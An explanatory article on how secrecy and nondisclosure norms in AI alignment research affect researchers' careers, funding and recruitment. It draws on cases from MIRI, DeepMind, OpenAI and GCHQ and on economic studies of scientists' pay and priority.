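# How nondisclosure norms affect alignment researchers' careers and recruitment

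## What are nondisclosure norms, and why do they matter to a research career?

Nondisclosure norms in AI alignment are rules or shared expectations that research results stay unpublished unless there is a reason to release them. In most of computer science, researchers publish by default. Alignment researchers who withhold results usually fear that publishing would help someone build more powerful AI. Withholding results also makes it harder for them to build a career, because scientists win jobs, collaborators and students largely through work that strangers can read. Someone who has published nothing for three years has little work from that period to show a potential employer or collaborator.

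### Why some alignment research stays private

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines alignment as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable AI systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under hostile or unfamiliar conditions. "AI safety" is broader and also covers company procedures and government standards.

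Work on making a system do what people want often makes the system more useful too. A capability side effect is the help that alignment research gives to people who are making AI systems more powerful. For example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) on OpenAI's alignment team wanted language models to follow a user's instructions instead of merely continuing a text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they describe hiring 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank a model's answers. They trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as a reward signal to adjust the first.

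The adjusted models made up facts about half as often on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. Raters preferred the answers of an adjusted model with 1.3 billion parameters (the tunable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose the adjusted one about 85% of the time. So a method meant to make models behave well also gave OpenAI a better product from a model less than a hundredth the size. OpenAI published the method, and alignment researchers still disagree about how much it sped up the industry.

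That side effect showed up in the experiment itself, but others might take years to appear, or never appear. A tool that shows what a network has learned might help a researcher catch a dangerous tendency, and might equally help an engineer find out why the network is underperforming. Researchers can't take back a paper once it is online, so some wait until they have a better idea of what a result could lead to.

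### Four arrangements that people confuse

A researcher who "can't publish" may be under any of four arrangements, which differ in what they forbid and who enforces them.

A voluntary norm rests on agreement, and the main sanction for breaking it is colleagues' disapproval. One person may decide to hold a result back, or an organisation may decide for all its staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, coined the term "nondisclosed-by-default" in its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) for results that stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them. Conjecture, an alignment company, wrote an internal policy of tiered sharing, with rules for who may know each class of information. An organisation's norm is not entirely voluntary for its employees, who must accept it or work elsewhere.

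Under a publication review, the employer reads a paper before its authors may submit it, and can ask for changes, delay it or block it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tightened its review and added a six-month embargo (a fixed delay before publication) for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The Financial Times first reported this in April 2025, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing. Review at least gives authors a chance to publish, but the field moves so fast that another group may well publish the same result during a six-month delay.

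A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids passing on specified information. It covers conversations as well as papers, and breaking it can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. Company policies on confidential information work similarly. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 after investigating how they handled sensitive information. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had earlier got the company's permission to discuss a safety proposal with an outside researcher, and says he removed company secrets from the text before sharing it.

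A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticising an employer, sometimes even after leaving, whereas a non-disclosure agreement restricts sharing information. Some DeepMind staff in Britain found in late 2026 that their contracts contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just resigned, posted the wording and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law already voids any such term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which roughly means reporting a crime, a legal breach or a danger to health in the public interest. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and dropped the post-employment part for new hires. Current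 employees told The Washington Post that they want it removed from existing contracts too, according to NDTV's summary of the interviews, *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

One person can be under several nondisclosure norms at once. The clause that Kirsch posted came from a confidentiality agreement, and DeepMind's researchers were also subject to its publication review.

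### Two motives for secrecy

Secrecy is risk-motivated when a result is withheld because releasing it might do harm, and commercial when releasing it would help competitors or embarrass the employer. Navaie treats the two as separate constraints on openness. DeepMind's tighter review is mostly commercial, since the Financial Times found that it most affected papers that might expose weaknesses in products or reveal valuable techniques. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that by January 2026 companies were withholding research they might once have shared, and that fewer ideas were passing between laboratories as a result.

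Commercial and safety motives for nondisclosure are hard to tell apart. OpenAI predicted in its charter, written while it was still known as a research non-profit, that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing. In the 2026 dismissals, the company was guarding the internal designs of its models, which are among its most valuable commercial secrets. The fired researchers had been warning colleagues that new designs of this sort could make AI systems harder to monitor. The same facts were commercially sensitive and relevant to safety, so a rule against disclosing them protected the company's commercial interests whether or not it also helped safety.

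If a hiring committee looks for a candidate's papers from the past three years and finds none, it learns nothing about the candidate's ability, whether the employer withheld the work for public safety or to protect its market share. To that extent, both kinds of secrecy harm a career equally.

Leading companies compensate researchers for secrecy with salaries that Nolan compares to those of professional athletes, along with equity and a CV entry that other employers recognise. A small non-profit can rarely match that. Commercial secrets also tend to expire, since a technique loses its value once rivals have it, while a result withheld as dangerous may never become safe to publish. Evidence from companies is therefore a fair guide to how secrecy affects a researcher's record, but a poorer guide to whether people will accept it.

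### How a research career works

Scientists have long seen open sharing as part of what science is. The sociologist Robert Merton, in a 1942 essay that Navaie takes as a starting point, called it communalism and counted it among four norms of scientific conduct. In machine learning, researchers usually share a new paper first as a preprint, a version that no reviewer has yet checked, on the free archive arXiv. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described this practice as routine in 2018, when MIRI broke with it. Researchers then submit the paper to a conference such as NeurIPS for review by other researchers. Many also release their code and report scores on public benchmarks, which are standard tests that allow direct comparison between systems.

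Researchers cite good papers, and employers look at a candidate's papers, venues and citations and ask senior colleagues for references. Academics call the resulting pressure "publish or perish". In *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute blamed this pressure for crowding out the question of why anyone should pursue a given project. The institute also found that the field's publication norms were fragmented and often contradictory. Researchers who considered withholding work because of its risks therefore had no settled rule to follow and a strong career incentive to publish.

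Researchers also change employers often. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to its rival Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Nolan reports. Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had since left. Anyone can repeat that count because the paper lists their names, but an outsider would have no such list for a team whose work stayed internal.

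Alignment is a small, young field, and much of its work takes place outside universities, in non-profits and companies. Researchers post results on specialist websites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Alignment organisations read those posts when they hire, but university departments mostly do not count them. Fellowships also matter, especially MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, lists contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several non-profits, and one who gives MATS as an affiliation. The list shows that fellows can publish alongside professors and company staff, though it is thin evidence for how much weight employers give a fellowship.

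This openness to unusual backgrounds probably makes nondisclosure more harmful at the start of a career. A newcomer without a doctorate can get noticed through one good forum post, but if they can't publish it, they have no thesis or professor's letter to show instead.

### What publication does for a researcher

The public record is the papers, posts, code and talks by which strangers can judge a researcher. Adding to it serves several purposes at once, so a researcher who withholds one piece of work can lose more than it first seems.

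- Publication claims priority, the recognition for having found a result first. A dated paper settles the matter. The author of a withheld result has no such protection against independent rediscovery, in which someone who never heard of the result finds it too, and may publish it.
- It shows skill to people who have never met the author. A reader can follow the argument, run the code and form a view without asking the author's employer for permission.
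- It draws criticism, and so gives the author a chance to discover mistakes. This is only a chance. In a pilot study of ten published alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external stress test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and one person did all the coding, but it suggests that alignment papers often go without formal checks even when everyone can read them.
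- It teaches. Students and newcomers learn methods from papers, and also pick up which problems experienced people think are worth the time.
- It goes with the researcher to the next post. Internal reports stay with the employer, as do the colleagues who read them, while a published paper keeps its author's name on it wherever the author works.

Colleagues inside the organisation may still criticise a withheld result and learn from it. But a researcher's credit for finding it first, and their ability to carry that credit to another job, depend much more on people outside.

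### How direct the evidence is

The most direct evidence on the drawbacks of nondisclosure comes from people who withheld alignment results because of risk, and from the organisations that asked them to. There is little of it, and most concerns MIRI. When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. The policy did produce some data, but nobody designed it as an experiment. MIRI's list of expected drawbacks, made at the outset, is a forecast by the people who chose the policy. First-hand accounts come from a handful of individuals, and there is no comparable group that kept publishing.

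Company laboratories provide less direct evidence. They recruit from the same pool and often employ the same people, but their motive is largely commercial, and many other things change at the same time as their publication rules. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa; by 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. Zeki's researchers suggest that tighter rules on publishing may have weakened the laboratory's appeal. But the five current and former employees who explained the recent departures to Nolan cited rivals' offers of cash and stock, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and falling morale. The timing alone can't separate these causes, and the publication rules may have played only a small part.

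Testimony from inside companies is also weak because the people who know most about secrecy may be the least free to describe it. The DeepMind employees who spoke about their contracts did so anonymously. Tomek Korbak, another researcher OpenAI fired, said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Those who do speak have often already left, sometimes on bad terms, so their accounts may overstate the damage and leave out the views of staff who are content or afraid to talk.

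Evidence from labour economics is even less direct. Economists who study how scientists trade pay against the freedom to publish can observe far more people than work in alignment, and can estimate how much pay that freedom is worth to them. But those scientists mostly work in other fields and keep secrets for commercial reasons. The history of older secret sciences, such as nuclear weapons research and cryptography, is the least direct source, but the only one that covers whole careers spent in secrecy. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper on when publishing research helps people misuse it, warns against applying another field's disclosure norms directly to AI. The effects of publishing depend heavily on how hard it is to protect against misuse and how many people could reproduce the work unaided, and both vary widely between sciences.

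## What does a researcher lose when work cannot be published?

When an applicant has no recent papers, an employer has to guess why. If the employer can't tell whether the work was secret or never done, they will underrate a good researcher from a secretive institute, because some other applicants without papers did very little.

### How an employer reads an empty record

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 people apply for a research post and half of them are strong researchers. Of the strong researchers, 60% have recent work that a stranger can look up, compared with 20% of the others.

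| | Visible result | Empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 30 | 20 |
| Other applicants | 10 | 40 |
| Share who are strong | 75% | 33% |

Suppose 50 of an employer's 100 applicants are strong, so each has a 50% chance of being strong before the employer looks at their record. Of the 40 applicants with a visible result, 30 are strong, which raises the chance for that group to 75%. Only 20 of the other 60 are strong, which lowers their chance to 33%. Even an employer with no prejudice against secrecy should therefore rate applicants without a visible result lower.

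Now suppose an applicant comes from an institute that forbids publication, and the employer knows this. Everyone there has an empty record, strong or not, so the gap is no evidence either way, and the estimated chance that the applicant is strong stays at 50%. That is well above 33%, but the applicant still loses to any rival at 75%.

The employer may also doubt that the publication ban was real. If it puts the chance at 50%, it should expect an empty record from 70% of strong applicants (the average of 100% under a ban and 40% without one) and from 90% of the others. If there are equal numbers of strong and other applicants, the chance that an applicant with an empty record is strong is then 70 out of 160, or about 44%.

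Real employers know more than this. If the institute is known for hiring well, its name is evidence too. If 70% of its researchers are strong, the applicant's chance of being strong starts at 70% rather than 50%. Papers from before the ban still count. A former colleague who read the internal work can vouch for it, and the employer can set a work test. Suppose strong applicants pass the test 80% of the time and the others 30% of the time. Passing raises the chance that the applicant from the secretive institute is strong from 50% to 73%, nearly level with the 75% for an untested rival who has published. But if the rival also passes the test, the rival's chance rises to 89%. And an employer who shortlists from CVs may never test an applicant whose CV lists no papers.

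The model also treats all visible results alike, although a poor paper can hurt its author. The percentages are therefore only illustrative, but in most hiring a visible result probably counts for more than an explained gap, and an explained gap for more than an unexplained one.

### How donors judge work they cannot read

Donors have the same problem as employers, and most of them never interview the researchers. Larks, a blogger who reviewed alignment organisations every year to help people decide where to give, faced this problem in 2018, the month after MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy. Larks accepted that some results were too dangerous to release and that MIRI was the sort of place likely to have them, but didn't see how donors could judge researchers without reading their work. An organisation might publish nothing because its results were dangerous, because it had no results,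 because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. Funding such organisations on trust would attract charlatans, but refusing to fund them would reward people for releasing dangerous results.

Larks considered whether major donors could read the secret work and endorse it, but saw no sign that MIRI was doing this. A year later Larks, who had given to MIRI for many years and thought its work groundbreaking, decided not to give, citing the lack of disclosure and MIRI's already large budget. By Larks's figures, MIRI's spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019, so other donors evidently felt differently or MIRI had reserves to draw on.

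Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher whose work MIRI funded, replied that it was fair to judge an organisation by its public output alone, but that a nondisclosure policy was no reason to disqualify it. A donor can ask whether the published work is worth the whole cost. Kosoy compared the unpublished work to management overhead, which also takes some of a donor's money without directly producing anything and is a bad measure of a charity for that reason.

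This works well for a group that publishes regularly and holds a few things back, as Kosoy does personally. It helps much less when an organisation publishes almost nothing, as Larks said of MIRI in 2018. Even a single public result can matter a lot to a funder. Commenters on Larks's 2019 review recalled that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier research but gave it a substantial donation after liking its published paper on logical induction. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. This account is only the commenters' recollection, but it fits the hiring example. If MIRI had withheld that paper, Open Philanthropy would have had only the work it disliked to judge MIRI by.

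### Losing a result to someone else

Employers and donors may eventually see a withheld result if its owner decides it is safe to release, but by then somebody else may have published it. Independent rediscovery is common in science. The sociologist Merton assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery in 1961, according to lecture slides by Carolyn Stein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley. A withheld result may also never be released. Larks knew of one that MIRI had decided to withhold in 2010 and, as far as Larks knew, had not released since. Larks wrote that people had perhaps forgotten it.

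An unusually well-documented case comes from British intelligence. Before the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages, and armies and banks sent these keys by courier. In 1969 James Ellis, who worked at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, realised that they could avoid this if the recipient took part in the encryption. In modern terms, the recipient hands out a public key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the private key that unlocks it. Ellis proved that such a system could exist in an internal report, which he dates to January 1970 in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, but he could not find a practical way to build one.

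Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a method of public-key encryption in 1973. He told the science writer Simon Singh that it took him half an hour (Singh 1999, *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*). In his method, the private key is a pair of large prime numbers and the public key is their product. Multiplying the primes is easy, but working backwards from a large enough product is very hard. Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson then found a second method, in which each side picks a secret number, sends the other a number calculated from it, and combines the number it receives with its own secret. Both end up with the same key, and an eavesdropper can't work it out.

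GCHQ classified all of this. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published essentially the same method as Williamson's second one. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT wrote up a method, now called RSA after their initials, that by Ellis's account differs only superficially from Cocks's. Both teams had worked independently of GCHQ, and they became famous among cryptographers. Cocks learned of RSA by chance one lunchtime from a copy of *Scientific American*, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*.

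GCHQ did not make the story public until December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* records that Ellis had died a month earlier. By 1999 a web search turned up 15 pages that mentioned Cocks and 1,382 that mentioned Diffie. The loss was also commercial. Williamson had wanted to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but senior managers overruled him. A company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million in 1996.

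Late credit can also go to the wrong person. When the US National Security Agency honoured the three men in 2021, its page *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credited Ellis with the system based on factoring, which Ellis had credited to Cocks. Ellis also wrote that people often gave him credit for Williamson's method, probably because he described it at internal meetings. Readers can now correct both mistakes from Ellis's history, which lists the dated internal reports.

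Some of the Americans' fame was for work that GCHQ never did. The agency decided that public-key encryption took too much computing power to be practical at the time. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that it also missed digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked how he had invented the idea, Ellis answered, "You people did much more with it than we did."

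Cocks did well at GCHQ despite the secrecy. Colleagues he had never met came to congratulate him, and he became the agency's chief mathematician. He told Chalkdust that people there shared half-finished ideas more freely than academics do, because nobody much cared whose solution it was. But GCHQ was a large, permanent employer that could reward him for work only insiders knew about. A young researcher at a small alignment non-profit can expect to need another job within a few years, and the next employer will not have seen their unpublished work.

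### What coming second costs

The GCHQ case is extreme, since few results matter as much as public-key cryptography. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) gives a more ordinary estimate from structural biology, in which teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most journals require teams to upload each finished structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records the date but usually keeps the structure hidden for two to six months, until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein could therefore find cases in which two teams had each uploaded the same or a very similar protein before either could see the other's. They counted the team whose structure was released first as the winner.

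They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. It was hard to predict the winner from a team's experience or prestige, so comparing winners with losers gives a reasonable estimate of the effect of coming second. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones. Losers were also nearly 20% less likely to get into one of the field's ten leading journals, which explains most of the citation gap, since the difference between papers in the same journal was only 4%.

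Scientists expect being beaten to publication to hurt them much more than it does. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who guessed on average that a beaten paper would get 59% fewer citations than the paper published first. They put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, but it was about 3% in the archive's data. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

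This is only partly reassuring for an alignment researcher with a withheld result, because about 85% of the beaten projects still became papers, and their authors kept that 44% share of the citations. A researcher whose employer never releases the result gets no citations for it. If the employer releases it after a rival has published, the paper may appear years late, whereas the losers in the study were usually months behind at most. Hill and Stein found that leading journals rarely if ever accepted a paper submitted after the rival's had appeared.

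Latecomers also have trouble proving that they did the work independently. Once a result is public, anyone can claim to have had it already, and readers can't easily tell an honest claim from a false one. The biologists could point to a dated upload, but a researcher with only internal notes needs some other dated proof of discovery.

The biology figures may overstate the loss in some respects. Two teams that solve the same protein get the same answer, but two alignment researchers with the same idea will probably develop it differently, so the second paper can still add something. Journal placement also caused most of the damage in biology, and journals matter less in machine learning, where people read preprints, so the penalty for posting the second preprint might be smaller.

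### Skipping journals is not the same as publishing nothing

Alignment researchers have argued for years about how much they need formal publication. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) sums up several conversations in which David Krueger, a university researcher, urged people working on AI safety outside universities to write their work up properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. They answered that it was a lot of trouble, that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to, and that they didn't know how to write such papers. Krueger replied that they were not reaching strangers with useful expertise, at a time when machine learning researchers were becoming interested in safety, and concluded half-jokingly that funders should pay only for "legible outputs".

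Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing builds a moat around a research topic, because anyone who wants to work on it has to ask the original researchers, and nobody more skilled can make their work obsolete. Krueger was not accusing anyone of doing this on purpose.

Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment and neuroscience, disagreed with the general rule. Byrnes thought that getting results into a conference would take some people so much time that they would do half as much research, or less. Byrnes had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work and considered that choice "not even a close call". Byrnes instead wrote blog posts for neuroscientists, emailed those whose work the posts discussed to ask for comments, and believed that far more of them knew the ideas as a result than would have read a journal article. Anyone who wanted something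 easier to cite could put a paper on arXiv without peer review.

David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, agreed with Krueger. He argued that researchers easily convince themselves they are making progress on work that reviewers would quickly show to be half thought out or a repeat of something the researchers hadn't read. Another commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, and some of them had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason they hadn't.

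All of them were arguing about work that anyone could read. Byrnes gave up peer review and the academic credit that comes with it, but he kept a public record of signed, dated posts that strangers could criticise and employers could check. Researchers who publish nothing lose that public record too. Byrnes's success is evidence that an alignment researcher can do without journals, but because his work was public, it isn't evidence that one can succeed without readers.

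The moat argument, that outsiders have to talk to a researcher to learn about their work, also fits secret work better than blogging. One commenter objected that people can read a researcher's Alignment Forum posts without talking to the researcher. Outsiders do have to ask about a withheld result. Even a researcher who doesn't want a moat misses the stranger who would have spotted a mistake or offered a job.

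Another participant in the discussion thought that open posting also has drawbacks, because researchers who only post on LessWrong risk having their ideas taken and certainly get fewer citations.

### Who loses most

Secrecy hurts a researcher's career more when they have little other work to show. In the protein races, Hill and Stein found that the losing scientists' later work drew 20% fewer citations than the winners' did. The gap was 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. Veterans have older papers and a known name, so one lost race changes readers' opinions of them less. Similarly, joining a secretive alignment group should hurt a researcher less after ten years of publishing than straight after a degree.

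Reputation also affects who gets the credit when two researchers find the same thing. When a well-known laboratory published before an obscure one, it received 65% of the two papers' citations. When the obscure laboratory published first, it received only 46%, less than its better-known rival. An unknown alignment researcher who withholds a result and then sees a leading laboratory publish it would be at a disadvantage both for being less known and for not publishing first.

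A reply to Byrnes pointed out that Byrnes has a doctorate, and that early-career researchers without one struggle to be taken seriously unless they have some other record. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute said stricter publication norms could be especially hard on new researchers from countries where AI research is just starting, who are already scarce at the major conferences. It was referring to tighter review by journals and conferences, but a private norm of silence leaves the same people with even less to show.

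Independent researchers, who live on grants and have no employer, are in some ways worse off than junior staff at a secretive institute. Junior staff can name the institute to explain a gap in their CV, and their colleagues have read their work. An independent researcher who privately decides that a result is too risky to publish can offer only their own word as evidence of the work, which leaves the next grant-maker in the position Larks described. If funders followed Krueger's advice and paid only for legible outputs, that researcher would have to choose between getting the grant and keeping the result secret.

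References can make up for much of what researchers lose by not publishing, if they know the right referees. Larks suggested that new organisations, which have no track record, should get more of their funding from people who know them closely. Individuals whose work is secret also depend on support from people who know them well. But a reference only helps if the employer trusts the person who wrote it. Praise from a famous researcher who has seen the withheld result might improve an employer's opinion of a candidate as much as a good paper would, while the same praise from a mentor the employer has never heard of may barely change it.

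## Do researchers avoid employers that forbid publication?

Some researchers avoid employers that forbid publication, but many will accept a ban if the pay or the work is good enough, and a sizeable minority hardly mind it. Economists measure how much people dislike a drawback of a job by the extra pay they want for accepting it, called a compensating differential. Dangerous jobs, for example, should pay more than safe jobs that are otherwise the same. If scientists dislike secrecy, secretive employers should also have to pay more. The main studies cover biologists and engineers, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment researchers.

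### Comparing offers made to the same person

Comparing salaries at firms that do and don't let scientists publish can be misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and the freedom to publish. Open firms might appear to pay as well as secretive ones even if every scientist in the sample had taken a pay cut to publish.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern controlled for differences in ability between candidates by comparing job offers made to the same person. If someone is offered $100,000 by a firm that allows publishing and $120,000 by a firm that forbids it, the gap can't come from a difference in ability between two candidates.

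*Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), lecture notes for economics students at MIT, describes Stern's study in detail. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc (a temporary research post after the doctorate) at leading universities and medical centres and looking for long-term jobs. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer, with 164 offers among them. Stern recorded the salary in each offer and asked whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded them for publishing, and whether the new hire could continue their postdoctoral projects.

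When Stern compared offers across different people, jobs with more scientific freedom paid slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. When he compared offers made to the same person, science-oriented employers paid about 17% less (an estimate of −0.19 in log salary). The pattern remained when he excluded university offers, so low university pay alone doesn't explain it.

Stern's model suggests that the pay gap may understate how much scientists value openness. Publishing can make scientists more productive, for instance by keeping them in touch with discoveries elsewhere, and they may bargain for a share of the gain. Suppose a scientist of ability γ values an open job at αγ, openness adds βγ to the firm's output, and the scientist receives a share φ of that addition. The difference in pay between the open job and the closed one is then γ(φβ − α), which is negative only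 if α is larger than φβ. If the scientist's share of the productivity gain were worth 5% of salary, a 20% pay gap would mean they valued openness at about 25% of salary.

Stern's sample of 66 biologists is small and more than twenty years old. Comparing offers made to the same person controls for differences between candidates but not between employers, and a firm that forbids publishing may be paying extra to make up for something else, such as duller projects. Stern asked detailed questions to control for such differences as far as possible. He also checked whether the science-oriented offers, which paid less, were less serious than the others, and found that accepted and rejected offers looked much alike.

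Williams raises a doubt that matters more for alignment. The study does not rule out that scientists wanted papers only to help them get their next job. Sauermann and Roach point out in *The Price of Silence* that scientists who accept lower pay for that reason may demand more later or leave. An employer might satisfy them with some other proof of ability that they could take with them, but that would do little for a scientist who thinks results ought to be public.

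### How much preferences vary

Stern's 20% is an average based on what employers offered. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, looked at individual preferences among more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing for no extra pay, while others would not give it up at virtually any price.

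*The Price of Silence* reports an earlier survey in which researchers asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in how much they let scientists publish. The difference between a person's answers is the extra pay they would want for accepting tighter limits on publication. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

In the 2014 study, people who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society wanted more pay in exchange for giving up publishing, while those who cared more about money wanted less. People who rated their own ability highly and people who had trained at top institutions also wanted more. These last two groups wanted higher salaries even from firms that allowed publishing. Sauermann and Roach concluded that a firm could keep its results secret without paying much extra by hiring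 people who care little about publishing, but might end up with a less able workforce.

Someone who says in a survey that no salary would persuade them might change their mind if they received a real offer. The self-ratings of ability could also be wrong, but the result for top institutions doesn't depend on them.

Researchers also lean towards industry or academia before any employer makes an offer. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science* that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about the traditional rewards of science, and more about salary and access to resources, than those who wanted an academic career. Secretive firms therefore recruit from a group that already minds secrecy less than scientists in general do.

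A later study, *A revealed preference analysis of PhD students' choices over employment outcomes*, inferred preferences from the jobs that PhD graduates of two major European universities took. When unusually many PhDs graduate together, the best jobs become harder to get or pay less, so a smaller share of the graduates take them. The kinds of job that lose share in crowded years must therefore be the ones people like best. By this test, PhDs valued highly ranked universities and research-intensive companies equally, which counts against the idea that scientists go into industry only as a second choice. But the study compares types of employer, not publication rules, so it doesn't replicate Stern's estimate.

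### What a salary premium can and can't fix

A ban on publishing shrinks the pool of willing candidates and changes who is in it. In a hypothetical example, an alignment institute offers $150,000, and 100 researchers, half of them strong, would take the job if they could publish. The institute then forbids publishing, and the researchers differ in how much extra pay they would want to accept the job.

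| Extra pay wanted to accept the ban | Researchers | Strong researchers among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 10 |
| $20,000 | 30 | 14 |
| $60,000 | 20 | 14 |
| No sum is enough | 15 | 12 |

If the institute pays nothing extra, 35 candidates remain, and only 29% of them are strong. A premium of $30,000, or 20% of salary, raises the pool to 65, of whom 37% are strong. A researcher who would have accepted $20,000 gets $10,000 more than they needed, while one who wanted $60,000 still declines. Doubling the premium to $60,000 raises the pool to 85, of whom 45% are strong, but 12 of the 50 strong researchers stay away whatever the institute pays.

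The premium is expensive because the institute will probably have to pay it to everyone, including people who would have joined without it. For a team of ten, $60,000 each comes to $600,000 a year, enough to pay four more researchers at the original salary.

A publication ban can make strong candidates harder to identify, which is a problem even for a small institute that might not mind a smaller pool. Ten strong candidates are plenty for two vacancies, but only if the institute can tell which ones they are. In the earlier hiring example, strong applicants pass the work test 80% of the time and others pass 30% of the time. Without a ban, 73% of those who pass are strong. With a ban and no premium, only 52% are, so nearly half of those who pass would be the wrong people to hire.

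These figures depend on how strongly ability correlates with the wish to publish. Sauermann and Roach found a positive correlation, but the strength used in the table is made up. If there were no correlation, a publication ban would shrink the pool without lowering its average ability.

Alignment may also differ from the commercial science in the surveys. People who want to contribute to society ask for higher pay to give up publishing, presumably because they see publishing as the way to contribute. An alignment researcher who thinks a result is dangerous may believe that withholding it benefits society, and so ask for no extra pay, or even prefer an employer who requires it. The surveys covered industrial jobs, so we can't tell from them how many alignment researchers feel this way. An institute that hired only such people would have a staff who agreed about the risks of publishing, and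 perhaps about much else.

### What AI employers believed in 2016

In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make things more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and later OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that it was fine not to share the science.

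Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court documents in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a public reply to Musk but omitted the part about recruitment from the main text of its post.

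TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that OpenAI's openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. One email can't support that conclusion, since other founders may have had other reasons. But the email does show that Sutskever, a leading AI researcher writing in private, expected openness to help a new laboratory hire and expected that need to pass.

When Apple hired Russ Salakhutdinov from Carnegie Mellon University in October 2016 to direct its AI research, *Apple Hires Carnegie Mellon AI Academic to Push Machine Learning* reported that the company had struggled to attract top AI talent because of its secrecy. Apple had begun sending people to the big AI conferences, but they kept a low profile while Google, Microsoft and Facebook showed off their work. In 2015, Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called Apple "off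 the scale in terms of secrecy", according to Cult of Mac.

In December 2016, Salakhutdinov announced at the field's main conference that Apple would begin to publish its research. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) says the goal was to attract and keep the best people. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) also gives this as the most likely reason, but notes that Apple had not said whether it would publish many of its findings or only those it considered safe to disclose.

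Apple's first AI research paper, on training with simulated images, came out within weeks (Reisinger, 2016, *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*). In July 2017, Apple launched the Apple Machine Learning Journal, a website where its engineers described their work (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Just Got More Public About Its Artificial Intelligence Plans*).

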